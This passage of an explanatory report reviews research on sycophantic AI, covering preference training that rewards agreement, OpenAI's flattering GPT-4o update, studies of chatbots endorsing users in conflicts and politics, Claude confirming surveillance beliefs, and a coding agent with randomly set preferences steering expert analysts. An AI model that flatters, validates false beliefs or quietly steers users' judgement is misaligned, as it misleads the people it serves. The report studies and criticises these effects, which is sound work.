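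*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses this kind of selection mathematically and tests it with a rule-guessing task. Among 105 people who used a GPT model with its default behaviour, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds (d = 0.24). Some of this rise could come from practice, because the figure compares people with their own earlier answers.

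Flattery can also work on people who know it is worthless. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which a computer praised people during a guessing game. Some participants knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played, but still rated their own performance higher than people who got generic feedback did. Someone following Bayes' rule would have ignored the praise, so people probably respond to more than the information in an assistant's agreement.

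### How training can reward agreement

Developers often train an assistant by showing people two answers and asking which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of such choices, gives each answer a score, r. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

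If agreeing with the user adds 0.4 to an answer's score, that answer will win about 60% of comparisons with an otherwise equal answer, instead of half. Developers fit the reward model to the raters' choices, so it learns to add the same 0.4 for agreement, and the assistant's training then rewards agreement.

The assistant can end up agreeing much more than 60% of the time. This kind of training makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a constant, β, sets how closely the assistant must stay to its original behaviour. If answers differ only in whether they agree with the user, the usual formula gives

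odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(0.4/β)

Suppose the assistant initially agrees with mistaken users half the time. With β = 1, it will agree with them 60% of the time after training. With β = 0.2, which lets training change it more, it will agree with them 88% of the time.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed that, to a first approximation, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases agreement if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than the others. This can happen even if raters don't value agreement itself, for example if they like friendliness and agreeing answers tend to be friendlier. In their computer experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

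Some evidence suggests that raters prefer agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in a dataset from Anthropic, matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But the same analysis found that people also tended to prefer truthful answers, which works against sycophancy. For example, if an assistant received a reward of 0.5 for truthfully correcting a mistaken user and 0.4 for agreeing, training would make it agree less.

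*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) weakens the explanation further. Across three datasets, the answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. The largest differences in favour of validation often came when agreement was appropriate. Raters therefore don't seem to reward flattery in every case, although even a slight preference could have a large effect once amplified.

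Preference training may not be the only cause, because next-word prediction also tends to continue a user's argument, as GPT-3 did in the social media experiment.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a change in training rewards contributed to an unusually sycophantic version of ChatGPT. The company began releasing this update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

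The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

For example, suppose the main signal scores unwarranted agreement at −0.5 and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score it at +0.8. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the total is −0.37, and training discourages unwarranted agreement. If the main signal has 60%, the total is +0.02, and training slightly encourages it, although neither score has changed.

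OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch check for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The trial had the same weakness as the thumbs-up reward, because both depended on what people liked at the time. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

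OpenAI wrote this account of its own mistake within days of the rollback. The account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the effects of other changes, such as those to memory, which OpenAI thought could make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI also didn't report whether anyone's opinions changed during the few days the update was available.

### Advice about personal conflicts

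An assistant can flatter people while contradicting them. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", it rejects the claim but approves of the person. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy and measures it in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

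The researchers first gave the models 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. Human advisers did so 39% of the time, and the models averaged about 87%, a difference of 48 percentage points. The Decoder reports that individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate. The paper's summary says AI models affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did, which is easy to misread because the models did so more than twice as often on these requests.

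These rates leave out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly criticised the person's actions. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers counted. The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pattern with other ways of counting.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether they were in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case chosen, but the models cleared the poster 51% of the time. Because the models had to choose between two verdicts, random answers would also have cleared about half of the posters, so the 51% figure alone can't distinguish flattery from poor judgment. It would help to know how often the models blamed posters whom readers had cleared,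 because a model that guessed would blame about half of those too.

Either way, a favourable verdict should not reassure the author very much. Even if the models cleared every author who was in the right, they would still clear 51% of those who were in the wrong. An author in the right would be only about twice as likely to be cleared, which is the ratio that moved Ana from 60% to 75%.

In a third test, Cheng and colleagues gave the models statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models endorsed the action in 47% of the answers that took a clear position. The researchers ran all these tests between March and August 2025, and the newest model was GPT-5, so the rates may be different for the assistants people use in late 2026.

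To find out how endorsement affects people, the researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined that they were the person in the wrong in a conflict from Reddit, then read an AI-written reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. These were the differences between people who got endorsement and people who got criticism, on seven-point scales:

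| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply supposedly from a human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Conversation about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, the effects in the real conversations were about d = 0.6 for feeling in the right and d = 0.3 for willingness to repair the conflict. About 75% of participants' letters to the other person apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after endorsement.

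The main weakness of these experiments is that no group talked to a neutral chatbot. The critical version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat people's actions as "morally unacceptable", so the gap between the groups may partly reflect criticism that made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often interpreted neutral replies as approval. This makes a neutral chatbot difficult to design, but a group that discussed an unrelated topic would have shown how much of the gap came from endorsement. It's also unclear who was to blame in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more certain.

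People rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and those who talked about a real conflict said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "honest", so someone who wants a second opinion may not realize that the model is only repeating their own.

### Political opinions

For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 preprint, Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some used a version told to validate their opinion on gun control, and others used one told to question it. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o without either instruction,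 and a control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic version made people's opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The version that questioned them reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These effects are much smaller than the 9.4-point shift chatbots produced in the British persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. However, people who already held extreme opinions had little room to move further.

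GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity. This seems to conflict with the high endorsement rates in the study by Cheng and colleagues, but assistants may behave differently on party-political issues. An assistant might refuse to take sides on gun control, like the neutral chatbot in the study by Fisher and colleagues, and then tell the same user that they were right to shout at their brother.

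In the second experiment, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5. In the third, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested whether facts or validation made people more extreme. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots provided facts, while others only validated or challenged the user. People who used the sycophantic chatbot became more extreme than people who used the disagreeable one when the chatbots provided facts, but there was no significant difference when they didn't. Validation did account for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

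This suggests that a sycophantic chatbot changes political opinions largely by selecting facts, as a one-sided summary does. The 2026 rational analysis explains the effect the same way. The experiment could still have missed a small effect of validation alone.

Selection may also matter in personal conflicts, even though a chatbot has few outside facts to offer about them. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If Ana tells an assistant about a row with her neighbour, the assistant has only her account, and it can make her more certain simply by not asking how he might see it.

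Participants in the political experiments preferred the chatbots that agreed with them and thought these were unbiased, but saw the ones that disagreed as highly biased. People also rated themselves more favourably on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. People who can choose between assistants may therefore pick the one that makes them overconfident and take its agreement as a sign of fairness.

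### Signs of harm in real conversations

Experiments usually measure one short conversation that researchers have set up. Anthropic has also looked for signs of harm in conversations people started themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 60% of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which people form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own or act against their own values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model removed conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. Anthropic's staff worked from summaries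 of groups of similar conversations and did not read the conversations themselves.

| What the conversation showed | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with roughly 5% each for society and culture and for health, and less than 1% for software development.

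Sycophantic validation was the most common way conversations risked distorting beliefs, well ahead of invented facts. In some of the most severe cases, Claude told people they really were under surveillance, using words like "CONFIRMED", and treated ordinary events as proof. Users often asked for this reassurance and built on it, so their beliefs tended to become more elaborate as the conversation went on. Some people ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed no regret.

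These figures don't measure how often assistants are sycophantic. The researchers rate mere sycophancy, or leaving a minor error uncorrected, as having only a mild potential to distort beliefs, so the 0.076% excludes such cases. Disempowerment also includes cases that need not involve flattery, such as people who have an assistant script every message to a partner or defer to its advice on most decisions.

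The ratings are also less precise than the percentages suggest. The AI model's rating was within one step of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four steps, so the model could rate a moderate case as severe and still be within one step. Even an accurate rating couldn't establish what caused a belief. Someone who thinks the police are following them may have thought so for years, and the analysis has no comparison group of similar people who didn't use Claude. But Sharma and colleagues think they may have missed many cases, because people who come to regret a decision often won't go back to tell the assistant.

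The researchers also analysed conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. OpenAI had added this kind of signal to GPT-4o's training. The share of such conversations rose over the period, particularly after May 2025. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any particular model, because the people who gave feedback may also have changed.

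### When agreement is useful

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the facts don't support the user, but some measures of sycophancy also count cases where the user is right. Iyer describes a 2025 study, *SycEval*, in which Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged three chatbots' answers on mathematics and medicine. They classed 58% of the interactions as sycophantic, including cases in which a chatbot gave up a wrong answer after a correct challenge. An assistant that never changed an answer would score zero on this measure, but users would be unable to correct its mistakes.

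Encouragement can also make people's beliefs more accurate. If Ana is 60% sure of something and the evidence justifies 90%, an assistant that makes her more confident moves her closer to what the evidence supports. Someone who blames themselves for a friend's bad behaviour may need to hear that they did nothing wrong. For one part of their study, Cheng and colleagues chose Reddit posts in which readers had blamed the poster, so that part can't show how often reassurance is deserved.

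People sometimes want comfort instead of an assessment. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that sycophantic praise can give emotional support in the short term, but may lead to overconfidence and emotional dependence if it continues for long. The paper offers a theoretical framework and doesn't establish how long is too long. OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described being supportive as a desirable quality with possible side effects, and noted that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. It might not even suit one user all the time. Someone whose father has just died may wonder whether they visited him often enough, and probably doesn't want a list of arguments on both sides. The same person may want such a list a month later when deciding whether to sell his house.

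Some evidence suggests that an assistant can be kind without endorsing everything its user believes. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone did not significantly change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, validation made conversations enjoyable, while one-sided facts made opinions more extreme. An assistant could therefore acknowledge that Ana is worried about the shops on her street and still tell her that shops on similar streets did well after a lane opened. But participants in both studies only reported their reactions to a brief exchange. To learn whether people would keep using a friendly assistant that often disagreed with them, researchers would have to follow them for weeks or months, with a more agreeable assistant also available.

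## Expert analysts and a coding agent with random preferences

A sycophantic assistant tends to favour whatever its user already thinks. In October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which professional analysts used an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors. The researchers had set the agent's preferences by flipping coins, so the preferences were unrelated to the analysts' opinions. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic's post about the experiment, describes a common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves.

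### Two reasonable options for every decision

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by asking 50 people with experience in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) to evaluate an advisory programme at a fictional farming co-op. Participants used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate whether the programme had made farms more productive, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

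Participants had to make four decisions about the analysis, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option each person's agent would argue for, and another determined which final recommendation it would favor. Participants did not know this. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the researchers instructed the agent not to distort the data and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

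The table combines the options, as described by Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, and other accounts of the study, with the agreement rates in OBOZ.UA's *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями*:

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or with larger farms counting for more | 90% |
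| How to compare the farms | Adjusted productivity levels, or changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members of the co-op, or only those in the programme | 81% |

### What the coin flips reveal

When someone's decision matches an AI tool's advice, the tool may have influenced them, or they may have wanted to do the same thing anyway. The coin flips make it possible to tell the difference. Suppose the agent has no influence and 70% of analysts choose yield per hectare. The agent's preference will match 70% of their choices when it argues for yield per hectare and 30% when it argues against it. The average is 50%, whatever the analysts prefer.

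In fact, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If both options are equally popular, people choose yield per hectare 86% of the time when the agent argues for it and 14% of the time when it argues against it. The difference is 72 percentage points. It stays the same if one option is more popular, as long as the agent argues for each equally often:

difference = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

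If no analyst chose an option because the agent opposed it, the agent's randomly assigned preference determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice whichever option the agent preferred, and half of those choices happened to match the agent's preference.

Participants who stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it argued for theirs. The agent therefore changed existing preferences, although some of these may have been weak. OBOZ.UA notes that experts often form a position during the analysis instead of starting with one.

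### From the analysis to the recommendation

The agent's preference had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of participants recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it didn't. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* explains that the researchers' main test also took account of a third option, prolonging the programme. That test estimated an effect of 17 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.069. If the agent's final advice had no influence, chance would produce a result at least this strong in the same direction about 7% of the time.

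But by then the agent had already influenced the calculations behind the recommendation. The programme had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth expanding. Suppose the programme's advice raised yields by 8%, but farms spent 6% more to follow it. Yield per hectare would rise 8%, well above the threshold, while yield relative to costs would rise only about 2% (1.08/1.06 = 1.019), which is below it. Both figures are correct, and which one matters more depends on whether the farms are short of land or money.

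In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A prediction rule based on so few people might be less accurate for a new group, but it makes sense that choices about the analysis would affect the conclusion.

The researchers also tested whether the agent led people to recommend a policy that didn't fit their own estimate. The estimated increase was 23 points, but it could have been due to chance (p = 0.110).

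### Repeating the agent's reasons

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify them, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

About half (52%) felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. According to OBOZ.UA, the agent had influenced these people about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more of the credit. Many writers who used inline suggestions also felt in full control, even when the suggestions had changed what they wrote about.

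Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, concludes that participants were presenting Claude's analysis as their own, apparently without realising it. The answers don't prove this, because participants may have known where an argument came from but seen no reason to mention it. Someone explaining why they wear a seat belt, for example, will probably talk about accidents rather than the person who told them to wear one.

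Some of the repetition may also be coincidence. There are only so many good arguments for measuring yield per hectare, and an analyst who chose it independently might give the same ones as the agent. Researchers could check this by comparing the answers with those of analysts who chose the same option without an agent. But coincidence is a poor explanation for answers almost identical to the agent's text.

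The answers also don't show whether the agent convinced people or they just went along with it. Few seem to have been trying to please the researchers, since Wright reports that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions and none suspected the coin flips.

### How much protection expertise gives

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for themselves. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people do a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid. When the aid failed to flag problems, people using it missed more of them than people without it did. They also often followed the aid's incorrect instructions even though their instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

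That experiment could count mistakes because there was a right answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance usually assumes there is one. In their own experiment, both options were defensible, so someone who followed the agent every time made no mistakes. The 86% therefore measures the agent's influence rather than any harm it did.

Expertise may still make people less likely to follow a coding agent. The participants were experts in causal inference, not farming, and Wright suggests that experienced farmers or co-op board members might have been less willing to follow Claude. Of the participants' choices, the comparison method was probably the closest to their training, and they followed Claude less often on it (82%) than on how to measure productivity (92%). But with 50 participants, that is a difference of about five people.

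Experts in their own field can also use an AI tool's text while rejecting its conclusions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes security analysts whose AI assistant drafted reports on possible cyberattacks. The analysts kept a median of 94.2% of the assistant's draft when they removed its recommendation, and 97.2% when they left the recommendation in. The assistant classed 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless, though an uncertain verdict is easier to overrule than a confident argument. Because the assistant's verdicts weren't random, it's unclear how often they influenced the analysts who agreed with them.

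Eleven other analysts in the Anthropic experiment chose to work without an agent. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. The group without an agent also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. The agent may have helped, but we can't tell from this comparison because the analysts without it had less experience on average.

The small sample matters less for the main result, because chance would almost never produce a 72-point effect. A bigger problem is that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to make the effect measurable. An ordinary agent might list the advantages of both options and have much less influence. The experiment also covered only one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8.

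### How a bias carries over to later judgements

Herdağdelen and colleagues did not measure long-term beliefs, so participants may have gone back to their usual methods the next day. A lasting influence is easier to detect when people make the same kind of judgement many times. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad.

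The first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition algorithm on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If an algorithm can't find a pattern in the answers, its best guess is always the most common answer. When the researchers trained it on random answers, of which 53% were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time.

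A new group of participants first judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For another 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the algorithm's answer and could then change their own. They changed it 32.7% of the time when the algorithm disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. The analysts switched more often, but unlike the algorithm, their agent gave reasons.

The participants' first answers also changed, although they gave these before seeing the algorithm's answer for the same faces. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials with the algorithm to 61.4% in the last, so people must have learned something from the algorithm's answers in earlier trials.

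The algorithm answered "more sad" about 15 percentage points more often than participants did at first. So in every 100 trials, there were about 15 more in which it answered "sad" and the participant "happy" than the other way round. Anyone who treated these disagreements as corrections would gradually answer "more sad" more often.

Participants' bias didn't grow when they saw other people's answers instead of the algorithm's. When the researchers told participants that the algorithm's answers came from a person, the bias grew, but by less than when participants knew the answers came from an algorithm. Both the algorithm's stronger bias and people's beliefs about AI therefore seem to have contributed to the increase.

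Participants saw the algorithm's answers throughout, so these results don't show how long the bias would last without them. Judging faces is also very different from forming an opinion. But an argument might influence an analyst for longer than a habit of judging faces as sad would. Someone who accepts Claude's case for measuring yield per hectare could use it again in their next evaluation, without an agent. To test this, researchers could give the analysts a similar task a month later without an agent and see whether the original coin flips still predicted their choices.

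### When to follow a reliable adviser

It can be reasonable to follow an adviser who is usually right. Suppose an analyst is right 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers, an adviser is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the probability that the adviser is right is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

An analyst with no other information should therefore switch to the adviser's answer. If the adviser is no better than a coin flip, the probability that the adviser is right falls to 40%, and the analyst should keep their own answer.

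An adviser's record is a reason to trust it only on similar questions. Claude Code may be very reliable at finding errors in code, but that doesn't qualify it to decide whether a co-op should care more about land or money. Participants couldn't have known that its preferences were random, so they understandably took its advice seriously.

People can also rely on an adviser that is consistently wrong. TecnoAndroid describes a 2026 study by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When AI gave them deliberately incorrect suggestions, they admitted not knowing much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

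In an online fact-checking experiment, however, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident about their own information. Even a biased AI can be worth following if accuracy is all that matters. Glickman and Sharot trained an algorithm on human answers that were right 63% of the time, and the algorithm was right 66% of the time. Copying it would have made the average person slightly more accurate but much more biased.

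TecnoAndroid argues instead that people can follow a convincing, methodologically sound case without giving up their intellectual independence. This is fair when someone has considered both options. But most of the analysts would apparently have accepted the opposite case if the coin had landed the other way, so the argument they heard can't have been clearly better than the other one.

Following the agent can also be reasonable for each analyst but misleading for readers of their results. Suppose ten research teams independently choose between two equally popular methods. At least eight will choose the same one about 11% of the time. If they all use agents that prefer the same method, and each team follows its agent 86% of the time, at least eight will agree about 85% of the time. Readers could mistake that agreement for ten separate judgements. In a survey of 1,260 social scientists in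 February and March 2026, 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents (Anthropic, *Coding agents in the social sciences*, 2026).

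## Labels, warnings and disclaimers

None of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment suspected that coin flips had set their agent's preferences. Telling people about an influence seems an obvious way to protect them from it and costs much less than rebuilding the tool, but it matters what they learn and when. If Ana's forum post is labelled "written with AI", her neighbours know how she wrote it but not whether the tool was biased. Ana could see a warning in the editor that the tool may be biased, or a more specific one that it leans against bike lanes. Someone could also explain all this after she has posted, which researchers call debriefing.

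### One message with three labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested the kind of label that the EU's AI Act requires for some content. In July 2024, they asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy, showed them a message in favour of it and then asked again. The researchers chose four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, because few people had firm views on them. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. One was told that an expert AI model wrote the message, another that a human policy expert did, and the third was told nothing about the author.

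The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The labels made little difference:

| Comparison | Difference in persuasion, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label and no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label and human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |

Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the message, so few had overlooked it. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it.

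A result like this can mean that labels have no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Based on the confidence intervals, the AI label could plausibly have reduced the messages' effect by as much as 1.73 points (about 18%) or increased it by nearly 2 points, compared with no label. It's very unlikely to have removed half the effect. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of 3 points, and argued in the preprint that anything smaller would be too small to be the main reason for a labelling policy. In the journal version, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) instead point out that even small effects can matter across a large population.

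Labels also don't change the beliefs of readers who already assume AI wrote the text. In the group without a label, 31% thought AI had written the message, so the label changed beliefs about authorship for roughly two-thirds of readers. If the label did remove 1.73 points on average, and only by changing those beliefs, it removed about 2.7 points for each reader whose belief changed. This effect will shrink as more people come to assume that unlabelled text is AI-written.

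The label's wording may also have softened the reaction to AI. "Expert AI model" praises the author as well as identifying it, and a plain "AI-generated" might have put more people off. Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points. But age was one of five characteristics the researchers tested, and a labelling law would add an AI label to unlabelled text rather than replace a human label.

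### Why a picture is different from an argument

Labels on images have had clearer effects. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labeling an AI-generated image reduced belief in the image's implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The labels also reduced people's willingness to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

An AI label gives readers more reason to doubt a picture than an argument. A picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it, so labeling it as AI-generated removes most of the reason to believe it. The claim that a bike lane would remove 40 parking spaces is true or false regardless of who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues make a similar point about their own messages, which relied on evidence, and expect labels to matter more if AI persuasion becomes more personal. For instance, a shopkeeper's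 story about losing customers is very weak evidence if the shopkeeper doesn't exist.

But labels have also sometimes made written arguments less convincing. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by AI than when they were labelled as written by a human. In another experiment, people who learned that advice came from AI considered the source less competent, but judged the advice to be just as good and were just as willing to use it. The results differ partly because researchers measure different things, and people can think less of an author while still moving towards the author's opinion.

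*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that an "AI-written" label made texts correcting health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for some of the loss. It also describes a study in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a human. Labels on text probably have some effect in some settings, but their effect on factual policy messages is probably small.

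### What someone needs to correct an influence

A reader who sees a label still has to work out what to do about it. In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke listed what people need before they can correct "mental contamination", their term for an unwanted influence on judgement. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives the example of a law partner who instantly dislikes a Black applicant and wonders whether his race affected her. She can't check, because she can't observe how she formed the impression.

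In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) restate the conditions for correcting a bias. People must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust that response.

A slant is hard to notice in inline suggestions because writers see the sentence the tool offered and not the ones it could have offered. Most participants in the social media essay experiment thought the suggestions were balanced. A reader of a summary would need the original document to notice what is missing. A slant may be easier to spot in a conversation. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, about half of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the slant when asked.

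People may also not want to correct the influence. Someone who asks for a summary of a 40-page report is trying to save time, and checking it against the report would use up that time. A person whose assistant agrees with them has even less reason to check, since they like the answer and tend to think it's objective.

Even a motivated user rarely knows how large the influence was. Suppose slanted suggestions moved Ana's support for the lane from 50 to 47. She finds out and adds 10 points to make up for it, which takes her to 57, further from her original opinion than she was before. If the influence is b and the correction is c, the remaining error is

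|c − b|

so a correction helps only if it is less than twice the influence. For Ana, anything above 6 points makes things worse, and few people can adjust an opinion that finely. Small shifts are therefore especially hard to correct, even for someone who knows about them.

Finally, a warned user has to be able to adjust for the tool's influence. Ana can delete a sentence about parking from her post, but she can't decide to stop thinking about parking, or weigh her nephew's ride to school if it hasn't occurred to her. A chatbot user can at least ask for the other side, although the same chatbot would supply it.

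Wilson and colleagues tested what happens when people know which way something biases their judgment but not by how much. They asked 408 students, none of whom knew much about the subject, to estimate how many doctors the local phone book listed. Most students first copied down a large ID number that had nothing to do with doctors. Students who saw no number guessed 219 on average. Those who saw the number and were warned that large numbers push estimates up still averaged between 487 and 539, depending on the wording and timing of the warning. Another group was wrongly told that large numbers push estimates down, and averaged 641. The students evidently tried to correct for the bias they were warned about, but those given the accurate warning corrected far too little. Students also thought the number had influenced other people more than themselves.

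In an earlier experiment, researchers offered a dinner for two as a prize for the most accurate answer, but this did not noticeably reduce the influence either. The experiment had only 58 students, so the researchers could have missed a moderate reduction.

Warnings can make people overcorrect for a bias. Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's review of the research, in which awareness of a bias sometimes removed it, sometimes led people to correct too little or too much, and sometimes changed nothing. For example, people who have kindness on their mind usually rate a stranger as kinder. But if they realise that something arbitrary put it there, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would. An experiment that compares only averages could therefore find that a warning had no effect when some people had overcorrected and others had ignored it.

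The wording of a warning can determine whether people correct for bias. In three studies with 333 students, *The smell of bias* compared two instructions. Students told that the context was biasing their judgement and that they should correct for it always did so. Students told to correct only if they felt there might be a bias did so when its source was obvious, but not when it was subtle. The usual notice under a chatbot's text box, that AI can make mistakes, resembles the second instruction, and slanted suggestions are usually subtle.

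### The writers who clicked through a warning

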